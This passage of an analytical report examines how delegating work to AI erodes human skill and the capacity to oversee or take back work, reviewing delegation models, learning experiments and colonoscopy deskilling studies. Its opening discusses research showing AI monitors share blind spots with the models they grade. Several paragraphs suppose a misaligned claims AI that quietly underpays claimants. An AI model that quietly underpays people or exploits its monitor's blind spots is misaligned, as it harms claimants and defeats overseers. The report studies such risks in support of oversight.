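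An AI monitor may share blind spots with the system it watches. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes were. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that level. Among the popular models compared, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

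Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers to hard exam questions. Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and marking exam answers differs from auditing insurance payments. But if the insurer's monitor runs on a model much like the one that settles claims, it may accept a low offer for the same reason that the other model made it. The monitor's 60 per cent would then be far too high for the faults this system tends to produce, although it would hold for faults in general.

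### The enrichment-paradox model

R depends partly on whether the remaining staff can still do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how that ability changes as people delegate to AI. Their main equation is:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, also from 0 to 1. dH/dt is the rate at which capability changes over time, t. The speed of learning is a and the speed of forgetting is b. The constant e, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn again through teaching.

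The first term on the right describes learning. It is slow both for people with little skill to build on and for those near mastery, and it stops if people delegate everything. The second term describes forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more and when they have more skill to lose.

A second equation describes how delegation changes. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and social pressure speeds this up when others already delegate. If people are sufficiently better than the AI, they take tasks back. For any K below 1, the two equations have two stable outcomes: people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or they lose all their skill and delegate everything.

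Park and colleagues then simulated a hundred people over 200 time steps at different levels of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. It fell most steeply near a K of 0.85, which the paper presents as a critical threshold. The paper's title comes from ecology, where more food for prey can destabilise the populations of both predators and prey.

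The simulations also suggested remedies. With K at 0.90, people who had to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI ended with 92 per cent more capability than people without this rule. Frequent AI breakdowns also helped, because they forced people to practise. If the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ended 2.7 times as high as with an AI that never failed.

### Forgetting and relearning in the equation

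Under full delegation (D = 1), the learning term vanishes and capability falls as exp(−bt). If b is 0.02 per week, people lose 21 per cent of their skill in 12 weeks, because exp(−0.24) is about 0.79. A Polish study found a fall of that size among endoscopists after their clinics introduced AI. Park and colleagues calculated b from that fall, so the match does not test the model.

The equation also shows what happens when an organisation switches the AI off. D is then 0 and the forgetting term vanishes. For people who start with no skill at all, the time needed to reach half of full capability is:

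t = [ln((0.5 + e)/0.5) − ln(e)] / [a(1 + e)]

With e at 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/a. The paper's supplement suggests 1/(ae) instead, which is 100/a. At the simulations' learning speed of a = 0.05, the two formulas give 92 and 2,000 time units. The larger figure assumes that relearning stays at its very slow initial speed, although in this model regained skill makes further learning faster. The paper's main text gives a recovery time of 78 units for the same e, close to the correct solution of 92.

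The paper's claim that a society would need centuries of practice to recover from a decade of delegation is therefore much too strong for these settings. In the model, dependence lasts if people keep delegating or if they relearn very slowly. The first is plausible, since people without skill will see that the AI does better and leave the work to it. The speed of relearning depends on a, which the paper sets to 1 when it estimates forgetting, 0.05 in the simulations and 0.013 in a fit to school test scores. If the time unit in that fit is a year, recovery would take about 350 years, yet children start school knowing almost no mathematics and reach the tested level in about ten years.

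Recovery could still come too late for an insurer even if it takes much less than centuries. If one time unit is a week, recovery takes 92 weeks, or about 21 months, and the invented insurer has six months to act. Park and colleagues recommend keeping e above roughly 0.10 through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. At 0.10, the recovery time falls to about 45 weeks, so this advice still holds despite the mistake about irreversibility.

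How soon an insurer would face this problem is just as uncertain. Full delegation would halve people's skill in about eight months at the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues estimated for endoscopists, but would take 29 years to do so at their rate for airline pilots. They give no rate for office work such as adjusting claims.

### Where the threshold comes from

The 0.85 threshold depends on where the simulated people start. They begin with capability (H) of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks (D). Under the paper's baseline settings, delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H, so for these people it grows at first whenever K is above 0.7. If they instead started with capability of 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent of their tasks, the equations imply that even at K = 0.90 their delegation would fall from the first step and their skill would rise towards 1. The threshold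 stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 in the sensitivity tests, but these varied only the rates, the social pressure and the scope of the AI, not the starting point.

Park and colleagues define scope as the share of tasks that an AI can perform and set it at 0.7, but it appears in neither of their equations. A reader who solves the published equations may therefore not get the published results.

The benefit of mandatory practice is also smaller than "92 per cent more" makes it sound. Capability ended at 0.305 instead of 0.159, so people who started at 0.8 still lost more than 60 per cent of their skill. Only a rule that reserved 40 per cent of tasks for people kept capability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience. Under the published equation, the loss is even greater. If people delegate a constant 80 per cent of their tasks, with the baseline values of 0.05 for a and 0.03 for b,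 their capability eventually falls below 0.01. To keep substantial skill in the long run, they would have to do more than 37.5 per cent of the work themselves. It is plausible that mandatory practice helps, because practice preserves skill, but organisations should not assume that reserving 20 per cent of tasks for people is safe.

The threshold is even harder to apply to real AI. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores on tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so by this measure AI passed the supposed threshold years ago. But exam scores are weak evidence of whether an adjuster will hand a disputed claim to AI, which may depend on company rules, liability and the quality of the software.

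### The data behind the model

To estimate forgetting, Park and colleagues took one measured decline from each of four fields and chose the value of b that reproduced it. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so these fits cannot show that skill follows this curve rather than another, as the paper acknowledges. The declines also measure different things. For pilots, Park and colleagues treated a 38 per cent failure rate on a task as a 38 per cent loss of skill. In the classroom study, students who had used AI scored 17 per cent below classmates who had not, but they may have learned less in the first place, whereas the equation describes forgetting.

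Park and colleagues present school scores as the main empirical test of the model. They fitted it to mathematics results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. With only three fitted parameters, the model accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in 102 scores, and it did better on a standard statistical criterion than curves with 16 or 30 parameters.

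This is weaker evidence than it looks. Three parameters shared by every country cannot by themselves give Finland and Indonesia different scores in 2003, so the fit presumably also takes each country's starting score as given. The rival exponential curve, by contrast, had to count its 15 country-specific starting points as parameters. Much of the variation may be the lasting gap between countries with high and low scores.

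Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much students delegate their mathematics, and the scores end in 2022, before generative AI was widely used. Each round of the test examines a new group of 15-year-olds, so a lower score does not mean anyone lost a skill. Curriculum changes, migration and the pandemic could all have affected the results. Park and colleagues concede the analysis does not establish causes and describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model.

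### How much practice to keep, and for whom

A rival model by Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, separates the effect of lost practice from the effect of growing reliance. If people delegate a fixed share p of their tasks, their skill settles at a single level:

Long-run skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + dp)

Here d is the strength of skill decay. With d at 2, people who delegate half their tasks end with a third of full skill, and people who stop delegating eventually recover full skill. The model produces separate, lasting high-skill and low-skill outcomes only when people adjust how much they delegate according to recent results. When the AI does better than they do, they delegate more and practise less, which makes the AI look better still by comparison. In this version, a small difference in initial skill or reliance can decide which outcome a person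 reaches, and a more capable AI leads more people to the low-skill outcome.

An insurer could break this loop with a fixed rule, such as having adjusters settle a fifth of claims themselves regardless of the latest performance figures. But with d at 2, spreading that work across all forty adjusters would leave each with only 11 per cent of full skill. On these assumptions, eight adjusters who did all of it and never delegated would keep full skill, and they could handle urgent claims and train others. The total amount of human work would be the same. Huang and Vishnoi present their model as qualitative and did not calibrate it, so the case for concentrating practice depends on whether skill really decays that strongly.

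*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. The firm gives up some output today to keep workers involved, because it may need them later. As the AI becomes more reliable, that need becomes less likely and the firm has less reason to keep them involved. Competition for staff can strengthen the firm's incentive, since workers prefer jobs that build skills, but it directs the firm's investment towards workers who are already skilled.

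This model includes only failures that the firm can see, such as an outage or a case outside the AI's competence. A claims system that runs every day but underpays claimants without anyone noticing would count as perfectly reliable. If the insurer used its record of outages to decide how many adjusters to keep, it would keep too few to deal with misalignment.

The speed of relearning also depends on what other firms have done. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends an earlier model by Caosun and Aral, who warned that apprenticeships need experienced practitioners to teach them. In Catrinescu's simulation of a firm with junior and senior staff, AI adoption does not reduce output until 2032, and reduces it by only 1.5 per cent by 2035. By then the firm's capacity for work that the AI cannot do has fallen by about 41 per cent. The dates depend on an assumed path of adoption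 and on a guess about how fast AI absorbs expert knowledge, but the order of events matters for R, because the firm would see almost no warning in its output. If its competitors had made the same choice, experienced teachers would be scarce across the industry, and the a in Park and colleagues' equation would be lower for every firm.

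## Controlled experiments on unaided skill and catching errors

The remaining staff's ability to notice a fault or take work back depends on how fast people lose skill when a machine does the work, and on how much less newcomers learn. Experimenters can estimate both by giving some people a machine, taking it away and comparing them with people who never had it. Most recent experiments with AI concern skill formation, since the participants were learning something new. The most useful experiment on skill loss among experienced workers is an older one with airline pilots.

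### Learning a new programming library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that run several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with it, and half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone knew there would be a quiz afterward, which they took minutes later without AI.

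The engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent and those who coded by hand averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the two researchers work. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread within a group), which means an average engineer from the AI group would have beaten only about 23 per cent of those who coded by hand. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

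The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find an error in code and diagnose it. The AI group was also worse at reading code and working out what it does. Both abilities matter for noticing AI misbehavior, because a reviewer who doesn't understand what code does can't tell that it does the wrong thing. Engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the task, including some about Trio's central ideas, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin suspect that this is how they learned to debug.

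Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who left all the coding to it were the fastest and scored 39 per cent. Four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their bugs were the slowest and scored lowest, at 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts scored 65 per cent, close to the group without AI, and two who had it write code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

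If such a loss of skill made each of the invented insurer's forty adjusters a quarter less likely to notice the low offers, the chance of a report within six months would fall from 70 to 59 per cent. Cutting the adjusters from forty to four would lower it to 11 per cent. A drop in quiz scores may not mean a matching drop in noticing, but on these numbers dismissing adjusters reduces the chance of a report far more than weakening their skill does.

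Working developers reported a similar change in habits in a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). They said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often, and that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They also reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. The survey recorded what developers believed they did, so it can't show whether they now miss more bugs.

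### Understanding and extending an agent's code

The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial answered questions in a sidebar, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself and leaves the programmer to give instructions and review the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent, and the others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

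The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Agent users understood much less of it, scoring more than 0.80 standard deviations lower. In a final task, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from more accurate code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that difference, the agent users did worse.

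This is mildly encouraging for an organisation that wants to take work back, because people who inherit a good product can make small changes to it even if they understand it poorly, at least on the same day. It is much less encouraging for noticing errors, because inheriting the product doesn't help a reviewer find a hidden fault.

Careful review was associated with better understanding. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file answered 78 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent for those who sent the next instruction without reviewing. There were only seven careful reviewers, and they had known more about web programming beforehand. They still scored below the average for students who had written the code with the chatbot.

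### Giving up sooner

Someone who suspects a fault often has to keep investigating before they have anything to report. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials, with 1,222 people in total, that measured how often participants skipped problems as well as how often they solved them.

In the first trial, 354 American adults solved fraction problems. Some had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first twelve problems. The assistant had been given the solutions, so participants could get each one by typing "answer?". They then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, the AI users solved 57 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. The AI users also skipped 20 per cent of these problems, compared with 11 per cent for the others.

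This first gap is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by using the AI. In total, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial, with 667 people, they screened everyone on problems done without help. The gap shrank, with AI users getting 71 per cent right against 77 per cent for those without AI, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third trial, with 201 people, tested reading comprehension. AI users got 76 per cent right against 89 per cent for the others, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations, and skipped 8 per cent of questions against 1 per cent.

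Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't have made people forget school arithmetic, so this is hardly skill erosion in the usual sense. The people without AI had just practised on the earlier problems, while many AI users had practised very little. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and an adjuster whose job was at stake might try harder.

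In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 participants solved puzzles by using logical clues to put six objects in order, earning one point per solved puzzle. During the middle 20 minutes, two groups could give up part of a point to have an AI tell them where one object belonged. One group gave up 0.1 of a point for this help and the other 0.18, while a third group never had AI. Once the help was removed, all three groups were equally accurate, but the 0.1-point group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI.

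The paper also reports that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who didn't. That comparison is weaker, because participants chose whether to ask. A more useful result for employers is that participants did worse without AI than their performance with it suggested. An insurer would likewise overestimate its ability to take work back from AI if it judged that ability by its adjusters' current output with AI.

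### Students who learned less and students who learned more

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two designs of AI tutor on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. A second used the same model, instructed to guide pupils with hints partly based on teachers' input. A third had only textbooks and notes.

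The ordinary chatbot raised grades on the practice problems by 48 per cent, but when the pupils lost access they scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. The hint-giving tutor raised practice grades by 127 per cent and largely removed the later harm, but it did not improve unaided grades. The researchers decided who got which tutor, so the difference between the two groups can't be due to keener pupils choosing hints.

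Access to AI improved students' unaided test scores in an experiment at Middlebury College in the United States. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some were allowed to use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent of these did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent.

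Part of the gain lasted: on a surprise test a week later, the AI group was still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, and its new essays, written without AI, also earned better marks. These later estimates are less certain, because gaps that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve to fifteen. During the first test, more students in the AI group broke the rules, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain on that test to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

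The Middlebury result is not an outlier. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that gave students AI and then tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those experiments used systems built or restricted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary work tools. It is still strong evidence that AI help does not generally damage learning.

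### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is how students used the time AI saved them. Students at Middlebury had nothing else to do with it, so they wrote less and read more. At home they might have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses were mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. But time can't explain the contrast with Shen and Tamkin's study, in which the AI group worked almost as long as the other group.

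What people asked the AI to do explains more. Among the Middlebury students who used it, 61 per cent worked with it on their own essays, mostly by asking for explanations, and only 9 per cent had it do the writing. Their essays were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61 per cent said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI.

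Such comparisons could reflect differences between people who ask for hints and people who don't. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked for experiments that randomly steered learners towards one way of using the same tool, and found six. In four of them, steering people away from ready-made answers raised their later scores.

The tests also measured different things. The Middlebury tests covered facts and ideas, which a chatbot explains well. In the programming and fraction trials, the assistant could carry out the steps that people later had to perform alone. AI may therefore help people learn material they would otherwise read about, but make it harder to learn skills they would otherwise practise. If so, a junior adjuster could use AI to master the wording of a policy and still never learn to spot a doubtful repair estimate.

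An early trial, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), fits this reading. Beginners who trained with a code generator did as well without it as beginners who had trained without one, both right after training and a week later. The group that used the generator had also practiced changing code by hand during training.

AI can also supply the practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with 968 people who practised empathic conversation while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations. This is some evidence that simulations could train new adjusters, although reading a fire report is a very different skill. Teachers have also given students code with deliberate faults. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), students reported practising how to read, trace and repair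 plausible programs, much as a supervisor of AI must, but their reports don't show that they got better at it.

### Experienced workers

People who already have a skill may gain from tools that hold beginners back. Autor registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, of an AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims, with lawyers at several levels of expertise. According to Contractor and Reyes, senior lawyers did better unaided work after using such a drafting assistant, but junior lawyers did not. Similarly, Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found in competitive programmers' practice records that signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most programmers, but not among those on elite contest rosters. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as fewer failed attempts, so this evidence is much weaker than evidence from a trial.

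None of this shows what happens to experts after years of watching a machine. Stephen Casner and colleagues studied this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much of the automation they could use and grading their flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised.

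The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, they lost track of the aircraft's position or were unsure which navigational step came next, and some did not recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) likewise cites the study as evidence that rarely practised cognitive skills degrade most.

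Bainbridge warned that both manual control and knowledge fade without use. Casner's results with pilots suggest that knowledge fades faster. This makes problems harder to notice, because recognising a broken instrument depends on that knowledge. An adjuster in the same position might still fill in an estimate correctly but no longer see that the claim makes no sense. However, the study had only 16 pilots and no earlier test of the same people, so it cannot show how much any of them had lost.

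Aviation regulators have responded by encouraging practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, and its European counterpart gave similar advice. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management recommends that airlines build these opportunities into normal operations, taking workload and conditions into account. US rules also require airline pilots to train in simulators to fly manually in emergencies such as stalls and unreliable airspeed readings. If Casner and colleagues are right, hand-flying is not enough practice on its own, and pilots should sometimes navigate without the map too.

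Adjusters could practice in the same way by settling some claims without the AI system's summary or suggested payment. Airlines can arrange practice cheaply because the pilots are still in the cockpit and on the payroll, but an insurer that has gone from forty adjusters to four can keep only those four in practice.

### Whether people keep checking

Skilled people may still stop checking an automated system for errors. In a classic experiment on automation complacency, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had 24 people without pilot training operate a simulated cockpit. Participants kept a target centred and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about a third of the misses when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high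 and low. In a further experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the misses.

So people can check a machine well when checking is their whole job or when they regularly have reason to doubt it. The supervisors of a claims system that is right almost every day have no regular reason to doubt it, and they usually have other work.

Holding people accountable can help them catch an automated aid's errors, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance on a simulated flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid. Accountability for something narrower, such as response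 speed, did not have this effect.

Professional pilots reacted differently in an earlier simulator study, where holding them formally accountable did not lower their error rates (Mosier et al., 1998). Pilots who felt personally responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers had not created that feeling, so these pilots may simply have been more careful people. Formal accountability may have made little difference because pilots already feel accountable.

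What an insurer holds adjusters accountable for probably matters more than whether it holds them accountable at all. Adjusters have a reason to open the file if they answer for wrong payments, but a reason not to if they answer for the number of approvals per day. Accountability also can't give people knowledge they lack. The people who used agents in Balepur and colleagues' study could have been as conscientious as anyone and still not have understood their own code.

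### Minutes of exposure and years of replacement

The recent trials gave people AI for very short periods, and most tested them the same day.

| Study | Time with AI | Delay before test | Unaided result, compared with people without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | up to 35 minutes | minutes | 0.74 SD lower |
| Balepur and colleagues | up to 50 minutes | none | understanding over 0.80 SD lower than with a limited chatbot |
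| Liu and colleagues, second trial | under 15 minutes | none | 0.20 SD lower |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 minutes | a short break | equally accurate; slower after cheap help |
| Bastani and colleagues | part of four 90-minute sessions | same session | 17% lower with the chatbot; little difference with the tutor |
| Contractor and Reyes | up to 35 minutes | none, then one week | 0.28 SD higher, then 0.21 SD higher |

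SD = standard deviations.

People may do worse when a tool is taken away but recover by the next morning, so an immediate test can't separate a lasting difference from a temporary one. Trattner therefore separates the immediate effect of having or not having a tool from the effect of earlier use on later work with new cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how long their effect lasts. Fan cites evidence that some harm does last. In a trial of 120 students, those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who studied in the traditional way.

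Even a lasting effect can't be multiplied by the number of working days in a career. An engineer who learned little about Trio in one afternoon may close the gap by learning it from the first serious bug, or may hand that bug and every later one to the AI and fall further behind. A single session can't show which will happen. In medicine, nobody has followed trainees long enough to find out. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that the medical researchers who coined the word, which describes trainees who never acquire a skill because they rely on AI, say there is no direct evidence from medical training.

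The experiments also measure individuals, all of whom kept doing some version of the task. After a layoff, an organisation loses most of the people who did the task, along with their tacit knowledge and the time they would have spent teaching newcomers, so the trials could understate the damage to its capacity to take the work back. They could also overstate the damage, because an organisation can respond in ways that no participant could, by running drills, rehiring former staff or concentrating the remaining practice on a few people.

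These experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of fault that matters most for correction. The assistants in the fraction and puzzle trials were given the right answers, and the failures in the cockpit experiments were obvious to anyone who looked at the right gauge. None of the experiments tested whether people who had worked with an AI system for years would notice that it had begun to pursue the wrong goal.

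An insurer with many branches could test this on itself. It could choose at random which branches automate first, plant the same faulty decisions in every branch's files every few months, and count how many each branch reports. Once or twice a year, it could also switch the system off for a day and measure how many claims staff settle correctly. Fan proposes a similar approach for learners that would link records of how they use AI, with their consent, to regular tests without it. The insurer's test would take several years, and managers would have to agree in advance to keep some branches fully staffed until it ended.

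## Field measurements in clinics and labour markets

Colonoscopy clinics already hold some of the data that such a test would need. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen, and because clinics can switch it off, researchers can measure how well the same doctors do without it. In Poland, doctors' unaided detection fell after clinics introduced AI, but a larger Norwegian study found no clear change.

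### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of a procedure determined whether the software was on. The study compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. It excluded each clinic's first hundred procedures after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

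The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. It fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The data are reasonably compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points (the 95 per cent confidence interval). According to Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, each extra point of detection goes with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer. If that relation also holds for falls in detection, a six-point loss would raise the risk by about a fifth.

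It is less certain that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic procedures in the later period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Total workload may not have risen, since screening had stopped, but the pace of work and the kind of patient could have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. But the reason for referral was not recorded in 37 per cent of cases, so the adjustment could not account for every difference between the patients.

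Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks data on withdrawal time, which is how long a doctor spends looking while pulling the camera back. Doctors who hurried to get through a waiting list would find less, whether or not they had ever used AI.

In the procedures done with AI during the same months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent they had found before AI arrived. AI raised detection by about a fifth in 44 randomised trials described by Spadaccini and colleagues, so if doctors and patients had not changed, the rate should have been around 34 per cent. Either the doctors had become worse even when using the software, or something else had lowered detection in all procedures. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that some trials overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with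 doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. A change in patients or pace would fit their data about equally well.

The losses were also uneven. The two clinics with the highest initial detection rates lost 8.4 and 12.1 points, while the counts for the other two imply losses of about 1 and 4. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that a clinic with an unusually good autumn would tend to do worse in winter anyway. That could explain why the best clinics fell furthest, but it would explain the combined fall only if the four clinics as a group had also had an unusually good autumn.

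In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more benign reading, in which doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps focus more on other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) likewise concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

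### The Norwegian result and the loss it cannot exclude

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures between November 2021 and June 2025. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the one it disagrees with.

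Pedersen and colleagues counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure needs no laboratory analysis, because the doctor judges the size by eye against an instrument. It includes some polyps that are not adenomas and excludes all polyps under 5 millimetres.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
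| Unaided procedures before / after AI | 795 / 648 | 1,075 / 1,045 | 678 / 476 |
| What the doctor had to find | adenoma or cancer of any size | polyp of 5 mm or more | polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Rate after AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something after AI. For the experienced Norwegians, the lower end of the interval is 0.76, which would reduce their starting rate of 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, a loss of roughly 5 points. The Norwegian study therefore narrowly rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate. A true loss of 2 to 5 points would fit both intervals. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the two odds ratios about 7 per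 cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different things, and it is too early to say that they contradict each other.

A change in the mix of patients probably made the Norwegian veterans look slightly worse. In the last phase they saw fewer patients returning for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer, and doctors find something in about half of such patients. Based on the published counts, the change in reasons for referral alone would lower the expected rate by about half a point, compared with an observed fall of 1.1 points.

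The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and the rise disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. They were also still learning, and their average procedure in the last phase came almost two years after they joined the study, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm from AI. Neither study had a concurrent comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which would have been the best guard against such time trends.

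### Forgetting or inattention

The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may exist only while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. The exposure figures also fit this suggestion. If doctors lost skill simply by using AI, the Norwegians should have lost more, because the experienced ones each did about 180 procedures with it, while the Polish study recorded about 39 per doctor, not counting the excluded early procedures or any screening.

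Inattention on AI-free days would explain this better than forgetting. If inattention is the cause, an organisation could recover its staff's performance soon after switching the system off, which would help it take the work back. Inattention would be worse for noticing faults, because supervisors have to do that while the system is running. The Norwegian averages cover about 170 procedures per experienced doctor after AI, so a short dip at the start might also not be visible in them.

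Another possible explanation is that doctors lost only the ability to spot tiny adenomas, a loss that would show up only in the Polish measure, not the Norwegian one. Consistent with this, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous sort) found per procedure in Poland was almost the same before and after AI was introduced, though these were too rare for a precise comparison.

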